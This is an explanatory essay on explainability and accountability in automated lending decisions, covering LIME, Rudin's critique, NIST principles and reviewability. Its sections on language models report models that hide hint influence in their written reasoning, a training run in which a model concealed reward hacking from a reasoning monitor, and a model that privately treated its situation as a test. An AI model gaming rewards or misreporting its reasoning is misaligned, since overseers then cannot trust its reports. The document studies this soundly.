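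Putting a human in the loop can place that person in a moral crumple zone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that organisations use this arrangement to leave difficult questions to their staff's judgment when they should examine whether the system suits the task. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people who bear responsibility need both the discretion to decide and a reason to fear punishment, and people in a moral crumple zone have only the second. Baum and colleagues wanted Herbert, the human resources manager in their example, to receive the system's reasons so that he could be responsible for rejecting an applicant. Under the 2025 framework, he also needs the power to overrule the system.

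### Loan staff who explain decisions they didn't make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found that doctors could overrule their automated systems but bank employees could not. They interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled work or recommended decisions. In the banks, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and staff told customers the decision.

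A banker described the result: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They call the wider pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers must answer for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the system.

The staff often had little information with which to explain decisions. A loan officer's system returned only answers such as "no" and "refer with caution". When two friends in very similar situations applied and only one got a loan, the officer could only apologise. Finance workers wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change, which a counterfactual explanation would tell them. These workers needed explanations they could pass on to someone else, whereas XAI researchers often design explanations for the person using the system.

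A better explanation wouldn't have solved every problem. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers could tell from experience that the system had missed something important, but they had little opportunity to record an exception or change the result. Our applicant, who missed two payments while in hospital, might likewise meet a loan officer who agrees that the penalty is unfair but still has to defend it.

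Workers who are formally free to disagree with software can also feel pressure to follow it. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the system's recommendation became the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee has to immediately justify rejecting a bad recommendation, even though they may have to answer for it later if they accept it.

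The study is small, and only five of the 16 participants worked in finance. Each role that Lee and colleagues identify comes mainly from one industry, so they can't tell whether the workers' needs arose from the role or the industry. They didn't interview customers or the executives who bought the systems. The interviews took place in the same sessions as a design exercise published in 2024, so they describe older software than the study's 2026 date suggests. The workers mostly spoke of having to explain decisions, which is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense, and they may not suffer the consequences that Elish's operators did.

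In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić studied experts in banking, biotechnology and recruitment who had to present AI decisions they couldn't overturn. They identify four ways the experts explained these decisions to clients: masking, showcasing, enhancing and calibrating. Whether the experts kept their authority depended in part on whether clients recognised their expertise and whether the experts had opportunities to learn.

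## Whether the reasons a system states are the reasons for its output

Staff who pass a system's reasons on to customers depend on those reasons being true. If a lender's refusal letter gives missed payments as the reason, but the refusal depended on something else, the applicant will dispute the wrong thing, and an ombudsman will ask the lender to justify a rule it didn't apply.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

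*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a developer trained a text generator on human-written explanations and attached it to a model that scores applicants. The generator's explanations would probably sound sensible, but nothing in its training would tie them to what the scoring model had computed. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since faithfulness can have legal consequences. A nonsensical explanation would at least prompt the applicant to ask questions.

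*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things to learn, teach, check someone's understanding, assign blame or persuade, and plausibility mainly helps with persuading. A lender that tested several kinds of letter and kept the one customers found most satisfying would be selecting for plausibility. The ratings that Gyevnar and colleagues collected for self-driving cars measured something similar.

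### Changing the stated reason

The most direct test of faithfulness is an intervention. The tester changes the factor that the explanation cites, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. Applied to our lender's formula, it gives these results:

| Change to the file | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | Refusal |
| A different postcode | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | Refusal |
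| One missed payment instead of two | 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 | Approval |
| Two years at the address instead of one | 8 − 6 + 2 = 4 | Refusal |

A letter that gave the missed payments as the reason would pass the test, but one that gave the postcode would fail, because changing the postcode doesn't change the score. In the last row, one more year at the address changes the score but not the decision, so the tester should look at both.

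Keeping everything else the same matters just as much. Suppose half of the lender's last 100 applicants live in the north of a town and half in the south, and missed payments are much more common in the north. The formula refuses 45 of the 50 northerners and 5 of the 50 southerners. Someone comparing the two groups would suspect the postcode, and the rule "refuse people from the north" would match the formula's decision in 90 of the 100 cases. But changing the postcode on any one of those files would not change its score.

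The pattern could still be evidence of indirect discrimination. But the lender would then have to justify or change the penalty for missed payments, and a promise to ignore postcodes would achieve nothing.

Someone who can run an opaque model can still test a stated factor in this way, but establishing whether a whole explanation is faithful is much harder. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can differ between tasks and models. It describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

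### How LIME approximates a model

When nobody can follow a model's arithmetic, a common solution is to build a simpler model, called a local surrogate, that imitates it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works with any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

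1. LIME describes the case as a list of simple features that are either present or absent.
2. It creates variations of the case by removing features at random.
3. It runs the original model on each variation.
4. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original case.
5. It fits a short weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the explanation

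ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, f is the original model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The formula therefore selects the simple model with the lowest total of error and complexity. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use the error

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

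where z is a variation and z′ is the same variation written as a list of present and absent features. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues handle complexity with a fixed limit on the number of features in the explanation.

A surrogate can be the best available fit and still describe the model wrongly. Suppose a rival lender uses the same formula as our lender, but deducts nothing for one missed payment and 6 points for two. Our applicant scores 3 with both lenders. To explain the score, LIME removes missed payments from the record.

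| Missed payments left on the record | Our lender's score | Rival's score | LIME's imitation of the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Only the first | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Only the second | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 9 | 9 | 10.5 |

If all four rows have equal weight, the best-fitting sum deducts 3 points for each missed payment in both cases. The two lenders would send the same explanation, but it would be correct only for our lender.

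This could lead someone to miss out on a loan. An applicant with the same record who earns £20,000 would score 4 − 6 + 1 = −1 with either lender. Suppose one of the missed payments is a bank error. A letter that attributes 3 points to each missed payment suggests that correcting the error would raise the score only to 2, so the applicant may not bother. With the rival's model, the correction would raise the score to 5, which is enough for approval.

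The explanation also depends on how LIME weights the variations. If it halves a variation's weight for each payment removed, the estimate for the rival's model rises from 3 points per payment to 4, although the model and the applicant are the same. With more features, LIME can test only some of the possible combinations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty this sampling introduces.

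Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. In the example, the surrogate misses the rival's score by 1.5 points in every row but would match our lender's exactly, so reporting the fit would reveal the difference.

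### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether their case is in that 10%.

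Rudin adds that even a surrogate that predicts the model almost perfectly may use different features from the model. Most tools that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. These features are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a fairly accurate surrogate could attribute someone's high-risk rating to their being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by US courts. ProPublica fitted its own linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

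An explanation can be incomplete without being false, so the claim that every explanation must be wrong goes too far. "You lost 6 points for two missed payments" leaves out most of our lender's formula, but it is true. The objection is much stronger against a surrogate that uses a different calculation from the model's, such as LIME's imitation of the rival lender.

Rudin's case for avoiding opaque models altogether is more persuasive for lending. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and loan files contain that kind of data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. According to Rudin, COMPAS is no more accurate than three short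 rules based on age and past crimes. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She also notes that a company selling predictions could lose its profits if a simple model were good enough. A lender that buys such predictions should therefore have to show that a simple model would do worse.

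Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An imperfect explanation was enough to show that the classifier was unreliable.

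Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a similar argument for doctors. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with highlighted images than with the black-box system alone, because they better judged when to overrule the system. Another study found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge less encouraging evidence, including explanations that looked reassuring even though the model had never been trained.

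These benefits go mainly to people who use a system repeatedly, such as radiologists and engineers, and not to an applicant who sees only one letter.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximation is acceptable if users know where the explanation departs from the model. It points out that interpretable models are simplifications too, since they leave out much of the world they describe. The comparison is fair in science but less convincing for a loan. Our lender's formula may be a crude guide to who repays, but it is the rule the lender applied to the applicant. A surrogate can misstate that rule, and the lender would then be defending a rule it hadn't used.

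Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an accurate model may not describe how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who explain an accurate model and treat the result as a discovery about nature. Accuracy means only that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means only that the explanation matches the model. Similarly, an accurate credit model and a faithful explanation of it don't show that missing payments causes people to default. Both the missed payments and the default could result from an illness that is now over, and the lender would then need other evidence to justify penalizing missed payments.

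### Language models that write their own reasons

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole file, recommends a decision and writes, as Clara, "I was concerned about your missed payments." Clara's sentence is another output of the model and needs the same test as any other explanation, even though it may look like first-hand knowledge because the same model produced the recommendation.

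Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, adding a hint towards a particular answer and seeing whether the model switches to it. If it does, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue and then rationalise it in their written reasoning. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

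Those results came from older models. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write out long reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three of them with hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They looked only at answers that switched to the hinted option, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The table gives the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it.

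| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

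Reasoning models mentioned what had changed their answers much more often than the other models did, but they still often left it out. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. When the researchers had inserted an answer into R1's side of the conversation, it acknowledged that answer's influence 6% of the time.

The test was strict, because the reasoning had to indicate that the hint had changed the answer, not just repeat the hint. Models switched 1–5% of answers for no particular reason, so a few of the omissions may not have been failures. Chua and Evans point out that the tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

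A loan file could easily contain something similar, such as a staff member's note that the branch manager isn't keen on the applicant. If the note tipped the recommendation towards refusal, Clara's letter might discuss income and missed payments without mentioning it. To find out whether the note had affected the recommendation, the lender would have to delete it and run the file again.

Rates vary too much between hints to give any model a single honesty score. In its review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as dependent on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, not as a fixed property of a model.

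Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether applicant A is riskier than B and when asked whether B is riskier than A, its two justifications can't both be right. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

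### Whether written reasoning is thinking

In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that "intermediate tokens", the text a model produces before its answer, should not be called reasoning or treated as a record of thought. They accept that producing this text improves performance. But in the training method they describe, the developer rewards the model for a correct final answer without checking whether the steps leading to it are valid.

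Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's output, which its developers presented as a striking moment of insight. They argue that, while a person might say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind, the only change for the model is one more word in its context. They also mention that DeepSeek gave the released model extra training to reduce its mixing of English and Chinese. In their view, the company made the text look more like human thought because it wanted readable reasoning.

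*Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that intermediate tokens have no meaning that end users can rely on, even if they help the model. It argues that depending on them for monitoring in safety-critical settings is unwise until there is better evidence that they correspond to internal computations.

A model's stated reasoning can be useful evidence of what influenced its output, even though it isn't a reliable report. In Chua and Evans's tests, when a hint attributed to a professor changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model's text acknowledged the professor 59% of the time, which correctly identified an influence on the output. If the text doesn't mention a factor, that is much weaker evidence that the factor had no influence, since these models often left out hints that had changed their answers. The text can also affect the output itself, because one extra word, such as "aha", can change everything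 the model writes afterwards.

Someone could still predict Clara's recommendations well by adopting Dennett's intentional stance, but that wouldn't reveal why Clara refused this applicant. Applicants may not even see the original text. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 hid its intermediate tokens and sometimes provided a cleaned-up summary instead. A letter based on such a summary could be unfaithful because the summary misrepresents the text or the text misrepresents what produced the answer.

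### What happened when Google's training penalised written reasoning

Training a model to give better-looking reasons may improve the reasons without changing what the model does. Chua and Evans found indirect evidence of this. They asked GPT-4o to grade pairs of responses, and it graded those that didn't acknowledge the hint higher. A model trained on such grades would learn to leave hints out of its stated reasons.

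Google later observed the effect in training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means what researchers call reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

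- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the 26% rise, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would nonetheless have thought the problem was shrinking.

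In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A lender could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its compliance team marks down every draft in which Clara mentions an applicant's postcode, and the developer trains Clara on those marks. Clara might stop using postcodes, or might only stop mentioning them. The letters would look the same either way, but rerunning the files with different postcodes would show which had happened.

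### Translating a model's internal activity

Another approach is to examine what happens inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that Anthropic has used to audit its models. While a language model runs, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information.

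In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention this. The method can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation. An auditor who found that a lending model had inferred applicants' gender would have an important lead.

A description that mentions someone's gender would still only be a lead, because a model can represent gender without using it in the decision. The auditor would have to change that information and see whether the recommendation changed. The descriptions also come from a language model, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction but not, explicitly, faithful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including varying the prompt.

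Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described Anthropic's position on 3 December. The company's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and has moved towards work that can help with safety sooner. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

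Lindsey also says the issue is urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may therefore leave more out of their written reasons than the models Chua and Evans tested in 2025.

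### People also misreport their reasons

Defenders of machine explanations point out that human decisions are opaque too, and they can add that people misreport their reasons. Hatherley and colleagues observe that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, and that we rely on them anyway. The classic evidence is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

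In an experiment on "choice blindness" that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people picked which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

These studies closely resemble the tests of language models, because in each case the researchers knew about an influence or a swap that the explanation left out. They suggest that a lender would not solve the problem by having a clerk write the letter, since a clerk put off by an applicant's accent might sincerely blame the missed payments.

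Courts and employers can still usefully question the clerk, because they don't have to take the answer as an accurate report of the clerk's thinking. They can compare it with emails and the clerk's other files. If the clerk approved ten people who had also missed two payments but had different accents, the stated reason looks doubtful. A clerk who lies to a court or an employer risks punishment, and one who gives a reason in public can be expected to apply it to the next applicant. The clerk can also accept that the reason was bad and take responsibility for the decision.

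Clara's written reasons don't commit anyone in this way unless the lender adopts them as its own. If it does, the ombudsman can ask the lender why two missed payments justify a refusal, and request its other decisions to see whether it applies that reason consistently.

A lender that has kept the model, its settings and the original file can run Clara on that file again with a different name or postcode, as often as it likes. It cannot do this with the clerk, who cannot be made to forget the applicant. The lender therefore has little excuse for relying on what Clara wrote.

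## From principles of explanation to a framework for accountable systems

A lender can check Clara's stated reasons only if it has kept the file and the model and has given someone the job of checking. Published principles for AI rarely specify whose job that is. Williams, Cloete and colleagues point out in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that ideals such as transparency and explainability are fairly abstract. To turn one of them into a duty, a lawmaker or a company has to specify who owes what to whom.

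### The objection that explainability is the wrong requirement

By 2019, Microsoft, Google and many others had called for AI to be explainable in some sense. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the requirement should apply to decisions that can cause harm, rather than to AI itself. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she owes an explanation because she has hurt him, but when she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer. Robbins thinks it is as odd to say that AI in general must be explicable as it would be to say this of children. Refusing a loan therefore needs an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network makes the decision.

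Other uses don't, in Robbins's view. One example is a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. (Robbins mentions one worry, that operators might stop looking for cases the system hasn't flagged.)

Robbins also argues that an explanation of a refusal is useful only if somebody at the lender can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. But a lender that already knows the acceptable reasons could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that opaque machine learning shouldn't make any decision that requires an explanation.

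The catch is weaker than it looks, because knowing which considerations are acceptable doesn't tell a lender how much each should count. The lender may be sure that missed payments are relevant and still need past data to choose between a penalty of two points and one of three, and the applicant's loan depends on that choice. The lender could learn the weights from data and end up with a formula anyone can follow. The argument therefore supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, but it doesn't rule out machine learning for loans.

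Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations of AI outputs have no ethical value at all. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, and an explanation gives the doctor no further control. Nobody can check a loan refusal that way, so the reasons themselves have to be judged. But a post-hoc method only guesses at those reasons. Robbins compares it to asking an outside committee to explain a hiring decision without speaking to anyone who made it. The network might have found a proxy for race in a combination of features that no human would recognise, and an explanation in familiar terms would miss it.

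Robbins is too pessimistic in adding that we can't judge such explanations, just as we can't judge a translation from a language we don't know. People who can't read German can still follow translated directions and see whether they reach the station. Similarly, a lender can change the factor an explanation cites and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. This won't reveal a proxy that nobody thought to test, but comparing refusal rates between groups may. Robbins's criticism does apply to a lender that accepts a post-hoc explanation without testing it. The 2025 paper's remedy, avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required, is sensible for lending.

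### How an accurate system can lead to worse decisions

Other writers reject the requirement because they think accuracy is enough. They argue that if an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than a person, refusing to use it will hurt people. Buijsman (2026) replies in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even if performance is the standard, it should be measured for the person and the system together, because in high-stakes settings a person usually reads the system's output and then decides.

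People who work with AI advice often perform badly. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time, but people who had its advice scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of those who worked alone. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Relying on AI too much is also common. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

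Mistakes also have to be corrected afterwards. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and still object to the reasoning, but accuracy figures don't show what that reasoning was. They also don't show a developer why the system failed, which makes the same failure harder to prevent.

Buijsman's argument is weakest in its evidence that explanations help. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds, such as counterfactuals and lists of important features, have done little or nothing to improve how well people use AI advice. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have done better in a few studies. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite all these problems, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

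Buijsman's solution is closer to Robbins's position than their disagreement suggests. People need to be able to explain the final decision, and an organisation can arrange this even with an opaque system. For example, one health insurer's system pays high-scoring claims automatically and passes the rest to employees. They assess these claims without AI assistance, so every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

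Suppose our lender did the same with 100 applications. The system approves 60, and loan officers read the other 40 without seeing the scores, approving 15 and refusing 25. Each of the 25 refused applicants can ask an officer why. But the system still selects which applications the officers read, so if it wrongly gives low scores to people from one postcode, more of them risk refusal. Unlike in insurance, an approval can also do harm, when somebody borrows more than they can repay, so the lender would need to check the automatic approvals too.

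### NIST's four principles and who should meet them

The best-known principles for explanations come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The final version of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, September 2021) states all four as properties of a system. A system can't hold a duty, and the principles don't cover how an organisation uses the system once it is running. The last two columns of this table therefore go beyond NIST, with suggestions for who should hold each duty in the loan case.

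| Principle | What NIST requires | Who should meet it | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | The developer, by building it in, and the lender, by passing it on | The loan officer and the applicant |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | The lender, which can try its letters out on customers | The applicant |
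| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | The developer, by testing it, and the lender, by vouching for the letter | A regulator, auditor or court, because the applicant can't check |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only where its designers intended and when it is confident enough | The developer, by setting the limits, and the lender, by respecting them | The loan officer, who takes over the case |

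By itself, the explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter that falsely gave the applicant's postcode as the reason for a rejection would satisfy it. The same letter would also satisfy the meaningful principle, which requires that the reader understand the explanation. Only the explanation accuracy principle, NIST's counterpart to faithfulness, rules the letter out.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If one of our applicant's missed payments is a bank error, the explanation "You lost 6 points for two missed payments" is accurate even though the decision is wrong, and its accuracy lets the applicant spot the error. They also warn that making an explanation accurate can conflict with making it meaningful, since a complete technical account may be useless to most readers. A professor of neuroscience explains a finding differently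 to a colleague, a student and a parent. Similarly, the lender could give its auditor the full model and the applicant a short letter, provided the letter simplifies the same account.

NIST illustrates the knowledge limits principle with a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it can't find a bird when shown an apple, and that the picture is too poor when shown a blurred bird. Our lender's formula has no such safeguard. Someone who arrived from abroad last month and earns £30,000 has no missed payments on record only because they have no credit record, yet they score 6 − 0 + 0 = 6 and get a loan. The lender should send such applications to a member of staff.

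NIST describes a loan system's output as a decision to approve or deny. That wording merges the score with the lender's act of refusing, and Brookings wants rule-writers to keep the two apart. If they are the same, the duties in the table seem to belong to nobody.

### Records from commissioning to investigation

Even a perfect explanation of the score wouldn't show why the lender bought the system or how it settled on a threshold of 5. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore proposes "reviewability", which means keeping the records that outsiders would need to examine the whole process. The idea comes from English administrative law. Judges reviewing a public body's decision ask whether the official considered the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant and made the decision personally. They generally don't ask whether the outcome was right. They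 can often conduct this review without an explanation of the official's thinking, because the law imposes no general duty to give reasons.

Cobbe and colleagues don't want to impose public-sector standards on private companies, only to borrow this way of looking at a decision as a process. They divide the process into four stages and name three kinds of actor: managers, who commission a system, developers and users. Applied to our lender, the framework might look like this:

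| Stage | Steps | Records the lender should be able to produce | Who answers for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the lender wanted a score, its contract with the supplier, and whom the score might unfairly exclude | The manager who approved the purchase |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past loans the developer used, how it arrived at three points per missed payment, and the test results | The developer |
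| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Who set the threshold, each applicant's data and score, and each time staff overruled the system | The head of lending and the loan officer |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Complaints, audit findings and what changed afterwards | The compliance manager |

Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant to the people who will ask for it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, so the lender shouldn't simply record everything. Sending an ombudsman 40,000 pages of logs hides the answer as effectively as sending nothing. Records can also be missing by accident, which they call "unwitting opacity", as when nobody thinks to take minutes at the meeting where the threshold was chosen. A supplier may also refuse to share its part of the records. In Australia, an applicant couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated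 rental subsidies because it was a third party's intellectual property. A lender has to secure access to such information in its contract with the supplier.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is about connecting such records. Traceability means being able to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. According to Lima and colleagues, Kroll's conditions include transparency about the design process and reproducibility, and the tools include structured logs. For our applicant, a useful log entry would contain:

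- the file as it stood on the day: income of £40,000, two missed payments, one year at the address
- the version of the formula, with its penalty of 3 points and threshold of 5
- the score of 3
- the rule under which the lender refused, with the date and the committee that adopted it
- the letter the applicant received

To check a decision, an investigator needs the version of the formula that was in force when the decision was made. If the lender has since cut the penalty to 2 points, today's formula gives 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, and an investigator who used it would wrongly conclude that the lender had misapplied its own rule.

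AI agents that plan their own steps need a longer record. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that they log the circumstances at each decision point, the options they considered, which they took, their justifications, and the results. The paper notes that it is hard to know in advance what will be relevant. For example, nobody at our lender would have thought to log hospital stays until a refused applicant mentioned one.

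*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) observes that traceability shows how things relate to one another but does not establish whether a step was justified. A complete log can show that a committee adopted the three-point penalty in January, but not that it should have. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that fairness and contestability depend less on transparency than on understanding why a decision is correct. Somebody has to justify a loan decision, and the log at least shows whom to ask.

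### Tracking reasons and tracing people

A log may name someone who had no real control. The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, which Lima and colleagues used in their argument about counterfactuals, address this problem. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) developed these conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* with autonomous weapons in mind, but intended them for other systems too.

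We can test whether a system tracks people's moral reasons by asking whether its behaviour would change if a reason were different. Suppose our lender's managers believe that illness excuses a missed payment. Our applicant scores 3 whether they missed both payments because they were careless or because they were in hospital, so the formula fails to track a reason the managers accept.

The "system" here can include people as well as software. If a loan officer can consider the hospital stay and approve the loan, the lender's process as a whole tracks that reason even though the formula doesn't. An officer who only reads out the formula's result doesn't help the process track it.

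Tracing requires that someone in the chain of design and operation understands the system and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This is more demanding than traceability. A credit committee that approved the formula after a ten-minute presentation would appear in the log but might not meet the condition for tracing.

However, the committee couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse. Philosophers who write about tracing often discuss a drunk driver who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but was responsible for drinking beforehand. Similarly, a committee can be responsible for adopting a system it hadn't tried to understand.

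People can firmly control a system that serves a bad aim, so meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. If a lender's managers think illness is no excuse, the lender would pass the tracking test with the same formula. Applicants would then need an outside body to challenge the managers' reasons.

### Showing who did what, when and why

The framework so far mostly serves managers and investigators, but loan officers need help when they read the score. Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed "social transparency" for this kind of need. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes it as attaching a note of who did what, when and why to an AI output. The note can help people make better decisions without any change to the model, whether or not the model is opaque.

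The officer might read this note next to our applicant's score of 3: "In March, the Leeds branch manager approved an applicant with the same score, because both missed payments fell during a hospital stay." The officer now knows that colleagues overrule the system and why. The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had little opportunity to record such exceptions. The lender would also learn from a series of these notes that its formula is missing something.

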